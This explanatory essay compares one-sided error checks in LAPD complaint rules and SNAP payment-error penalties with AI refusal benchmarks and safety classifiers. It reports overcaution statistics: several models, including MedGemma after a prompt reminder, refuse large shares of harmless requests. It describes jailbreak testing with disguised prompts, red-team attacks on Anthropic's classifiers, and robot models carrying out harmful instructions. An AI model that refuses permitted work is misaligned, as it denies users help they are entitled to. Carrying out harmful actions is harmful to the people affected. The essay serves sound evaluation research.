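The best evidence that the complaint rules were responsible comes from comparison with other police forces. The ratio at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county and did not change its oversight, varied by no more than 4% after 1998. It also changed little at the department's nine stations that are surrounded by areas the city police patrol. Arrests within the city by other agencies, such as the FBI and the highway patrol, didn't follow the city police's pattern either. Within the city police, the ratio fell at 17 of the 18 stations.

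The 40% figure is probably the upper end of the effect. Prendergast compared serious crimes in the two forces station by station, controlling for the type of crime, and estimated an average fall of 26% between 1999 and 2002. The estimate is 12% when each station and crime type is weighted by its number of crimes. Both averages include 1999, when officers had barely begun to react.

### Other explanations for the fall in arrests

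The scandal might have reduced arrests, for instance if residents stopped cooperating with the police. Prendergast replies that the scandal broke in 1997 and 1998, well before most of the fall, and that the public didn't know about the 2002 change that preceded the recovery. He also compares the scandal with the police beating of Rodney King, which led to six days of unrest in 1992. A similar ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 18% after that, less than half as much as after 1998.

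Still, arrests in Los Angeles had fallen before without such a rule change. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that they dropped from 290,000 in the 1990–91 fiscal year to 189,000 in 1994–95. Some officials credited a shift to community policing, but other experts thought that shift had made too little progress to explain so large a drop. Prendergast's arrest data begin in 1997, so they cover only a short period before the 1998 change. The recovery after 2002 and the steady figures at the Sheriff's Department are therefore more persuasive evidence than the initial fall.

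He considers several other explanations. Officers might have changed which incidents they recorded as crimes, but arrests per emergency call and per patrol unit dispatched showed the same pattern. A 2001 agreement with the federal government limited stops and the use of force, but those limits don't explain why arrests rose from 2003. It also seems unlikely that complaints fell because officers behaved better, because recorded uses of force per serious crime rose by more than a third after 2002, and street stops rose from about 587,000 that year to about 874,000 in 2006.

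It is harder to show that officers pulled back because complaints came mainly from one side. If that were the reason, arrests should have fallen most for crimes without a victim, such as drug offences, where nobody is likely to complain about inaction. Narcotics arrests did fall somewhat more than others, but the difference was small and not consistently significant. Prendergast's explanation is that even when a crime had a victim, the victim had little influence over officers. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 complaints upheld for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most serious crimes never lead to an arrest, so a victim can't easily tell a lazy investigation from an unlucky one. His explanation is plausible, but if it is right, comparing crimes with and without victims can't rule out the simpler explanation that officers avoid any work that could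 get them into trouble.

A fall in arrests also does not prove that policing got worse. Some of the lost arrests may have been ones that officers should never have made, and Prendergast's own model allows for this. He finds possible harm in homicides, which rose by 49% in the city between 1998 and 2002 but stayed level in the Sheriff's areas. However, homicides had been falling faster in the city before 1998, so the trends in the two areas already differed. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

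The department's solution in 2002 closely resembled the first distortion in the 2003 model. Arrests recovered once commanders could set complaints aside, but complaints from the public then achieved very little. In the fourth quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008 combined, the department upheld 8 of 821 complaints of unauthorised force and none of 150 complaints of racial profiling. Prendergast would rather strengthen checks for inaction, by having supervisors review random samples of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up. This is one way to sample the cases that a system passed.

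### Penalties for wrongful payments in US food assistance

Complaints push officials towards granting too much. A penalty that applies only to wrongful approvals can push them the other way. In the notation above, an official who believes that an applicant qualifies will act on that belief and approve him only if (1 − q)g ≤ qd. If nobody penalises wrongful denials, d is zero, and the condition fails whenever the official has any doubt and any grants are checked. Real officials have other motives, including a wish to help people, but the penalty gives them no reason to approve a doubtful case.

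The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, now has a large penalty that applies to only one kind of error. States run the programme under US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rules, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

Every month, reviewers in each state check a random sample of households that receive SNAP to see whether each one qualified and received the right amount. They review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA* (2026). Small errors don't count. The threshold was $57 in fiscal year 2025 and is $58 in 2026, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's policy memo *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025). The findings are used to calculate the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments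 together as a share of all benefits paid, so an overpayment to one household does not cancel an underpayment to another.

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026). Their analysis, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the new penalties. They note that most overpayments went to households that qualified for SNAP but received too much, and that most errors were honest mistakes.

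The payment error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, but only among households that receive benefits. Suppose a family is entitled to $300 a month. If the state pays it $200, the rate includes a $100 error, but if the state wrongly rejects the family, the rate includes no error.

### How SNAP measures wrongful denials

Federal rules also require states to review a sample of cases in which they denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits (eCFR, *Review of negative cases*). These reviews produce the case and procedural error rate. In fiscal year 2024 the rate was 43.81% nationally and ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to a table in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

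A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice was late or unclear, or if staff skipped a required step. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* lists an overall rate of 44.5% for 2023, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of the cases, with another 2% marked insufficient. The overall rate is therefore not the share of rejected people whom states wrongly turned away.

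Even the 17% isn't exactly a rate of wrongful denials, because under the eCFR rule a reviewer tests whether the state was right to act for the specific reason it gave. Rejecting a household for the wrong reason counts as an error, even if the household was ineligible for another reason. Rejecting a family that qualifies on income but doesn't return a required document can count as correct. The sample also leaves out people who give up before they apply, perhaps because nobody answers the phone.

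The two rates also have different denominators, dollars for the payment error rate and decisions for the other, so nobody can add them together or conclude from them that one error is four times as common as the other.

### The 2025 budget law

The budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ties each state's costs to the payment error rate and not to the case and procedural error rate. From October 2027, when fiscal year 2028 begins, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of its benefits. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) gives the bands and the number of states that fell into each one in fiscal year 2025:

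| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| Above 13.32% | None until fiscal year 2029 | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

For the first year, states can use their rate from either 2025 or 2026. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the 2025 rates would cost states about $9 billion in total. States with the highest rates are temporarily exempt, so Georgia, at 15.21%, would pay nothing in the first year, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, may owe about $100 million.

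States can lower their error rates by making fewer mistakes, for example by training staff or improving computer systems, but this takes time. They can also serve fewer of the households whose cases tend to go wrong. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion in benefits, $100 million of it in error. Its error rate is 10%, so it owes 15% of the total, or $150 million. One group of recipients, who have irregular earnings, receives $100 million, $30 million of it in error. If new paperwork drives out the whole group, the state will pay $900 million in benefits, $70 million of it in error. Its error rate will fall to 7.8%, and it will owe 5% of the new total, or $45 million. The state will save $105 million, while the group will lose $100 million in benefits, at least $70 million of which was correct.

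No state can target households so precisely, and removing people at random would barely change the rate. The rate falls only if the households that leave have more errors per dollar than average. That is probably true of many families with changing incomes or complicated living arrangements, who also have the most to document. In any case, the state's bill shrinks as total benefits fall.

### How states have responded so far

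Bergh and Rosenbaum report that national enrolment fell by more than 4.5 million people between the law's passage and July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of recipients in May was already about as low as the Congressional Budget Office had expected it to be in 2030. Much of the decline has nothing to do with error rates, because the same law extended work requirements and removed many immigrants from the programme.

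Arizona had the largest fall, 55% between April 2025 and April 2026. After the law passed, the state demanded much more documentation. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, it apparently rejected applicants who couldn't prove who lived in their household, even when staff had no reason to doubt them, and some people reported being told to get a signed statement that nobody else lived with them. The state has since reversed that policy. Interviews by ProPublica suggest that efforts to comply with the law, together with cuts at the agency, led it to deny people who qualified.

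The timing supports this account. The Arizona Agenda, a local news outlet, points out that the new work requirements couldn't have removed anyone before November 2025, and enrolment was already falling by then. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that otherwise has little in common with the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, also blames the payment error rule. It notes that every state faced the same law, but the next-largest decline between July 2025 and February 2026 was only 20%, in Louisiana.

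The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since most states faced it and no other state reacted like Arizona. Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before it added the paperwork, so many applicants couldn't get through by phone or waited months for a decision. Those staff shortages would have cut enrolment even without a penalty. Other states have made less drastic changes. Illinois and Georgia now require most households to prove their eligibility twice as often, and each renewal is another chance for a family that still qualifies to lose its benefits over a missed form.

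Nobody has yet shown how many of the people who lost SNAP were entitled to it. The 2025 payment error rates mainly reflect the period before the law, as the APHSA's *Special Statement* (2026) emphasises on behalf of state agencies. Arizona's rate rose from 8.8% to 10.8%. The 2026 rates, due in June 2027, will show whether the state's new requirements reduced payment errors, but not how they affected eligible applicants. Reviews of denied cases will be more useful for that, though Arizona's case and procedural error rate of 28.85% for 2024 is only a baseline from before the change. Some of the state's lawmakers want to go further, with a bill that would require a payment error rate of 3%, according to the Arizona Center for Economic Progress.

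### Programmes that check the other side

US unemployment insurance, like SNAP, has reviews of denied cases. Under the Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, states audit random samples of both paid and denied claims. They sample denials separately by the reason given: too little past earnings, a disqualifying departure from the last job, or failure to meet a continuing condition such as looking for work. Auditors can therefore see which kind of denial is wrong most often, which a single error rate for all denials would not show.

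In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions publishes estimates of "unfulfilled eligibility" alongside its figures for fraud and error. This is money that claimants could have received if they had given the department complete and correct information. For example, a parent who doesn't mention a child's disability may receive less than the rules allow, even though no official made a mistake. Like SNAP's underpayment figures, these estimates come from reviews of people who already receive the benefit, so they leave out applicants whom the department wrongly turned away and people who would qualify but never applied.

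## Refusal tests that send only harmful or only harmless requests

People who test AI models can identify errors more easily than a benefits office, which has to work out afterwards which of its decisions were wrong. Testers write the requests themselves and decide in advance which ones a model should refuse. With little more work than writing a second set of prompts, they can measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Yet many refusal tests send only harmful requests, and some send only harmless ones.

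### How a refusal test works

Testers assemble a set of prompts and send each one to the model. A judge, which can be a person but is often another language model, decides whether each response is a refusal. The testers then report the share of prompts the model refused. This share is the model's recall if the prompts are harmful, and its false-positive rate, or over-refusal rate, if they are harmless.

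A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests may have recognised the harm in all 95. But it could also get that score by refusing anything that mentions weapons or drugs, anything in an unusual format, or 95% of all requests regardless of content. A test with only harmless requests has the opposite weakness, because a model that answers 98 of 100 may be good at telling requests apart or may answer almost anything.

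A model can look excellent when tested on only harmful or only harmless requests and still do poorly on the other kind. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful and harmless requests and tested 24 models on them. Gemini 3 Flash answered essentially all of the harmless requests, the best result of any model, but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful requests but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones, the worst result of any model.

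The simplest way to combine the two halves is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones:

harm gap = recall − false-positive rate.

The refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones is known in medical statistics as Youden's index. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that answers everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that refuses at random also scores about 0, however often it refuses. The score reaches 1 only if the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. Because the index gives both errors equal weight, a score of 0.80 could mean that the model refuses 100% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, or 80% and 0%, so testers still need to report both rates.

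### XSTest and OR-Bench

The best-known early test of over-refusal is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, published in 2025, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, which its developers wrote using language models, and 600 harmful ones to expose models that answer everything. Testers can use either benchmark to measure both errors, but a score from the harmless prompts alone measures only over-refusal.

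The result also depends on which harmless prompts the testers choose, because a model that does well on one set may do badly on another. Deniz and colleagues ranked models for over-refusal using their own new prompts and compared that ranking with those from existing tests. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with their own ranking was 0.60 for OR-Bench but −0.16 for XSTest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

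Neither benchmark covers disguised text, which researchers use to check whether a model's safety training still works when a request looks unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers that tested models with disguised or otherwise transformed prompts. Nine, including an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, included no harmless requests in the same form. A 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used a single harmless prompt as a control. Only one of the eleven, published in 2025 by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models wrongly treated disguised harmless requests as unsafe, and the figure reached 40% for one model.

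### Refusals of disguised requests

Zhang and colleagues filled this gap for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes from the JailbreakBench benchmark, once in plain text and once in disguise. The last two rows of the table show the scores for refusing every request and for answering every request.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: harmless refused | Disguised: harm gap |
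|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | +0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | +0.81 | 91% | 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | +0.79 | 93% | 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | +0.37 | 91% | 63% | +0.28 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The four models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 57 points when the requests are in plain text, but by only 8 when they are disguised. For harmless requests, disguise increases the range from 15 points to 69. A test that sent only disguised harmful requests would therefore rate the models almost equally, although Llama refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones and Qwen still distinguishes between them fairly well.

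Chance alone probably doesn't explain the remaining 8 points. In the team's simulations, four identical models typically differed by about 4 points on 100 prompts, and by 8 or more about 3% of the time. But the difference is far too small to rank the models by.

Mistral refuses only 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in disguise, so a test with only harmful requests would make the model look much safer when requests are disguised. But its refusals of harmless requests also rise, from 1% to 63%, and its harm gap falls slightly. That fall is within the range of chance, while the falls for the other three models are not.

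The models might have refused disguised harmless requests because they couldn't read them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to restate the disguised text. For the main disguise, three of the four models read harmless and harmless-looking text about as well as harmful text, to within 2 points. Tülu read harmless requests less well than harmful ones (78% against 88%), but the difference is too small to account for its harm gap.

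A second disguise gave different results. Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, a harm gap of +0.18, so its complete failure in the main experiment depended on the disguise as well as the model. The refusal rates on harmful requests also varied much more this time, but they still gave a poor ranking:

| Model, second disguise | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
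|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% | +0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% | +0.18 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% | +0.38 |

If the test sent only harmful requests, Mistral would rank first, but it couldn't read this disguise at all and refused everything, including the harmless requests. The researchers therefore don't assign it a harm gap. Llama would rank above Tülu, even though Tülu's harm gap is twice as large.

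### Separating the template from the disguise

These tests put each disguised request in a short template with a note that the text is disguised. A model might be reacting to the note rather than the disguise. To check this, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition with undisguised requests in the same template. They reran all three conditions, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

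| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: template only | Harmless refused: template and disguise | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: template only | Harm gap: template and disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

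With the template added, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests even though they were written in ordinary letters. The template alone accounts for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in Llama's harm gap, and for most of Tülu's drop. It made almost no difference to Qwen, whose drop came from the disguised characters. Someone who compared only plain text with fully disguised text would have attributed both effects to the disguise. Testing only harmful requests would have revealed little of this for Llama, which refused 93%, 99% and 98% of them in the three conditions.

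### What harmful-only tests miss during training

The four models were trained on different data by different methods, so comparing them can't show what causes the differences between them. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version from each of three training stages. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on preferences between answers, and the third by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on all three versions.

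| | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain: harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Disguised: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Disguised: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Disguised: harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Difference between the two gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

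For disguised requests, the harm gap rose by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38) because the model refused fewer harmless ones. A tester who looked only at the harmful ones would see just a fall in refusals from 99% to 94%, a change of five prompts that could be chance (p = 0.06). If anything, the model would seem slightly less safe. The same happened in plain text, where the developers had included training examples to reduce over-refusal.

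Training did not make the model better at handling disguised text relative to plain text. The harm gaps for disguised and plain text rose by about the same amount, so the difference between them was 0.35 at the start and 0.34 at the end. In an earlier analysis, the team had only the disguised results and concluded that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the disguise. They withdrew that claim after the plain-text test showed that the model had become less likely to refuse harmless requests, disguised or not. A test like this needs a plain-text baseline as well as harmless requests.

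### Limits of the experiment

Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts per condition, so they advise against relying on differences smaller than about 15 points. They tested small, open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest current ones. Their comparison across models relies mainly on one disguise. They used the same 200 prompts to set up their measurements and to report results, so they have not confirmed any figure on new prompts. They also report twelve defects in their measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were.

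Every model already refused more than 90% of the disguised harmful requests, so the experiment also can't show why the disguise has its effect. It may stop a model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may raise refusals of all requests until refusals of harmful ones can rise no further.

It also doesn't show that refusing disguised text is a mistake. Few people have a legitimate reason to write that way, and a developer might sensibly refuse it all. The researchers take no position on this, since they argue only about what the test can measure.

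### Why testers match harmful and harmless prompts

Any harmless prompts are better than none, but an easy set can make a model seem able to recognise harm when it can't. Suppose the harmful prompts are about explosives and the harmless ones are about cooking. A model that refuses every request containing the word "explosive" would have a harm gap of 1.0. If the harmless prompts were also about explosives, such as their use in mining, the same model would refuse both sets and have a gap of zero.

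Matching by theme, as JailbreakBench does, therefore rules out the subject as an explanation for the gap. Similarly, XSTest controls for wording by using alarming words in harmless questions. Neither kind of matching controls for everything. Zhang and colleagues' harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and their harmless ones 74, so a model could have reacted to length. Comparing prompts of similar length changed the harm gaps by at most 0.024, which makes that explanation unlikely.

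The most closely matched tests pair each harmful prompt with a harmless rewrite of it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) wrote 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as one telling it to ignore an emergency alarm. They had a language model turn each instruction into a harmless equivalent of similar length and structure. Each rewrite had to replace the harmful action with a helpful one, not just add "do not", and the robot had to be able to carry out the new action. Otherwise, a refusal might mean only that the robot lacked the skill.

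*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for robots that pairs most of its still images with several instructions, so testers can see whether a model changes its response when only the task changes.

Harmless prompts matched to harmful ones don't resemble ordinary use. Llama refused 10% of the plain harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' test, but its real over-refusal rate is probably far lower, because most everyday requests have nothing to do with weapons or fraud. If it did refuse 10% of all harmless requests, and one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. A matched test can show whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from similar harmless ones, but estimating how often it refuses real users requires a sample of their requests.

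The labels also need checking, since a correct refusal would be counted as an error if a prompt labeled harmless were actually harmful. Two annotators checked 200 of the harmless prompts in SSP-Bench and agreed that 198 were harmless. The two exceptions concerned medical terms for suicide methods and patterns in how people conceal narcotics. Errors this rare would matter little when models' over-refusal rates differ by up to 32 points.

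### Constant answers as a baseline

A results table should also show what a system would score if it gave the same answer every time. Calculating this requires only the number of cases of each kind in the test. Cui and colleagues include such baselines for their benchmark, in which a model sees an image and an instruction to a robot and chooses one of four responses: carry out the task, refuse it, ask for more information, or carry it out with safety constraints. A longer version of the test uses sequences of images and adds two responses, recovering from a failure and calling for human help.

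These are some of the results for still images:

| System | Correct type of response | Harmful tasks it would carry out | Tasks it would carry out without a needed precaution or refusal | Harmless tasks it would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry out | 24.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always refuse | 25.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always add constraints | 31.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
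| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 21.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.5% | 18.0% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 49.2% |

RoboBrain2.0-3B, a small model built for robots, would carry out just 0.4% of the harmful tasks, the same share as GPT-6 Astra. But it also restricts 96% of harmless tasks, and it picks the right type of response only 21.2% of the time, less often than a random choice would. Comparing that score with the baselines shows that the model can barely tell these situations apart.

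On the longer test, a system that always added constraints would choose correctly 30% of the time, and five of the sixteen models that Cui and colleagues compared did worse. One of those five, RoboBrain2.0-7B, had the opposite bias. It would have carried out 83.5% of the harmful tasks, but a test of only harmless tasks would have missed this because the model restricted just 1.8% of them.

Even the best models restricted between 40% and 50% of the harmless tasks with still images. Doubtful labels don't seem to explain this, because three experts who hadn't seen the official answers accepted more than one response for only 4% of the harmless tasks they checked. The scenes come from AI-generated video, so the rates may differ for real robots.

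When most cases are of one type, a system that always gives the same answer can score well on accuracy, like the hypothetical comment filter that removed nothing. Calculating accuracy separately for each type and averaging the results removes this advantage. The system gets 100% on one type and 0% on the others, so it averages 50% with two types and 25% with four.

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages scores from XSTest, which includes harmless requests, with scores from several tests of harmful requests. A model can raise its overall safety score by refusing more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones, and a reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell which happened.

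### Refusing questions that have no good answer

Models should also refuse some harmless requests. If a user asks for a company's revenue and the supplied documents give two contradictory figures, the model should say that the documents don't settle the question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. It doesn't measure how models handle dangerous requests, but its results include a clear example of the same measurement problem.

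The researchers took questions that leading models could answer correctly from a given text, then changed the question or the text to introduce a flaw, such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing fact. They counted it as an error to refuse when a mild change left the question answerable, or to answer when a more serious change made it unanswerable. Because the models had already answered the original questions correctly, the researchers could attribute failures to the flaw and not to the difficulty of the original question.

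On the version with short texts, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The first figure alone would suggest excellent judgement. GPT-4o also explained its refusals poorly, naming the right type of flaw only 54% of the time. When Muhamed and colleagues required a refusal to give the right reason, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 73%, but its score fell to 36% on questions that drew on several documents.

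### Do the two errors trade off?

Changing a single filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. It seems natural to expect the same tradeoff across AI models, with the safest ones refusing harmless requests most often. If this tradeoff always held, a tester might be able to infer one error rate from the other.

The evidence conflicts on whether safer models over-refuse more. Deniz and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates, which is a strong trade-off. Nakao and Takemoto find essentially no trade-off among the 72 models they tested as controllers for a hospital robot. They report a correlation of −0.099 between over-refusal and the rate at which models violated medical ethics, so a trade-off would appear as a negative number. The table reverses the signs of Nakao and Takemoto's correlations so that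 a positive number means a trade-off in both studies.

| Models | Correlation between safety and over-refusal |
|---|---|
| Deniz and colleagues, as reported | +0.84 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, all 72 models | +0.10 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, 7 Claude models | +0.89 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, 7 Gemini models | +0.82 |

The 0.84 correlation may be somewhat high. The scores that Deniz and colleagues publish for all 24 models give a correlation of about 0.77, which drops to about 0.63 without five closely related Qwen 3.5 models. They also report a safety score for Gemma 3 27B of 85.5% in their main results but 13.5% in their comparison of judges, and don't explain the difference. Still, even 0.63 is much larger than 0.10, so the two studies do disagree.

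One possible reason is that the prompts differed in difficulty. Deniz and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that came close to the boundary of what a model should refuse, and favoured prompts on which models disagreed. The harmless instructions for the hospital robot promoted patients' welfare. If these instructions were so easy that almost every model followed them, over-refusal would have varied too little to correlate with anything.

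The averages don't support this. The robot models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, compared with about 8% in the published SSP-Bench scores, so the robot instructions caused more over-refusal. Choosing prompts on which models disagree could still strengthen the correlation by emphasising differences in the models' general caution. Testing the same models on both sets of prompts would help to settle this.

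The choice of models is a better explanation. Models differ in how readily they refuse, which works like a threshold, but they also differ in how well they recognise harm. Greater readiness to refuse raises refusals of both kinds of request. Better recognition raises refusals of harmful requests and lowers refusals of harmless ones. In a mixed group of models, the two effects can cancel out, as in this made-up example:

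| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Good at recognising harm, strict version | 98% | 20% |
| Good at recognising harm, lenient version | 90% | 5% |
| Poor at recognising harm, strict version | 60% | 30% |
| Poor at recognising harm, lenient version | 40% | 10% |

The strict version of each model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so each developer faces a trade-off. Yet the rank correlation between the two refusal rates across all four is exactly zero.

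The robot study tested such a mixed group, from models with 0.6 billion parameters to the leading commercial models of early 2026. Their violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Llama-3.2-3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, more than any other model, even though every Llama model violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the harmful ones. Nakao and Takemoto found strong trade-offs within the Claude and Gemini families, where models probably differ less in their ability to recognise harm. These comparisons involve only seven models each, and the researchers made them after noticing the pattern, so they support the explanation but don't prove it. The explanation also doesn't account for the strong correlation in SSP-Bench, which covers several families and models of very different sizes.

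FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark from Scale AI on risks to national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version and reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score but the highest over-refusal score, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score and the lowest over-refusal score. OpenAI's o1 scored fairly low on both, so a model can do well on one without doing very badly on the other.

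Experiments that change a single model are more informative than correlations across many models, because they show what a developer has to give up. The results vary widely. In one very favourable trade-off, later training cut Tülu 3's refusals of plain harmless requests from 45% to 16%, while its refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100% to 96%.

Cui and colleagues had a less favourable result when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples. On the longer robot test, the share of harmful tasks the model would carry out fell from 13.9% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. The test has only 57 harmless tasks. The model's overall accuracy still improved, so anyone who looked only at the total or at the harmful tasks would have seen a clear success.

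A model can become far more restrictive and still be unsafe. Nakao and Takemoto reminded the 17 least safe robot models in their prompts to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and over-refusal didn't change consistently. But one medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to 96%, while its violation rate on harmful ones was still at least 72%.

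Even if results on harmful and harmless requests were strongly correlated, testers would still need to send both kinds. In SSP-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both responded safely to about 99% of harmful requests, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 32% of harmless requests and gpt-oss-120b refused 13%. Gemma 3 4B responded safely to 91% of harmful requests and refused only 0.4% of harmless ones.

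## Safety classifiers in use: what is known about blocks and about misses

Besides relying on a model's own refusals, many AI developers run a safety classifier. This is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a less capable model.

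Developers measure a classifier's two kinds of error differently. To estimate wrongful blocks, they run the classifier on a sample of real traffic and measure the share it blocks. Because almost all traffic is harmless, this share is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Misses are harder to find this way because a random sample contains very few harmful requests, so developers pay testers to write attacks and count how many get through.

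### Why the two figures don't combine

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the test attacks and blocks 500 of 1,000,000 real exchanges, or 0.05%. It is tempting to conclude that it stops 95% of misuse and almost never bothers anyone else. But both of these situations fit the figures:

| | Little misuse | More misuse, unlike the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges in the traffic | 100 | 1,000 |
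| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 450 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 550 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 405 | 50 |
| Total blocked | 500 | 500 |
| Recall on real misuse | 95% | 45% |
| Precision | 19% | 90% |

With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, as before,

block rate = rb + f(1 − b).

The traffic sample gives only the left-hand side of the equation, leaving three unknowns on the right. The catch rate on test attacks can't simply replace r, because r is the recall on harmful requests from real users, who may be more persistent than the testers, or clumsier, or may try something no tester thought of.

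Even if the 95% figure held for real misuse, anywhere from zero to about 0.053% of exchanges could be misuse, so anywhere from none to all of the 500 blocks could be correct. The block rate does show that, averaged over all users, the classifier blocks at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content written in ordinary language. The filters are a second defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

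The paper covers both errors, but its most extensive human testing and its lowest block rate belong to different systems:

| System | Blocks on real traffic | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of traffic refused | About 4,720 hours of attacks by people; none of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Improved method, similar subject matter | About 1.74% | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the same attacks, but no testers had targeted it |
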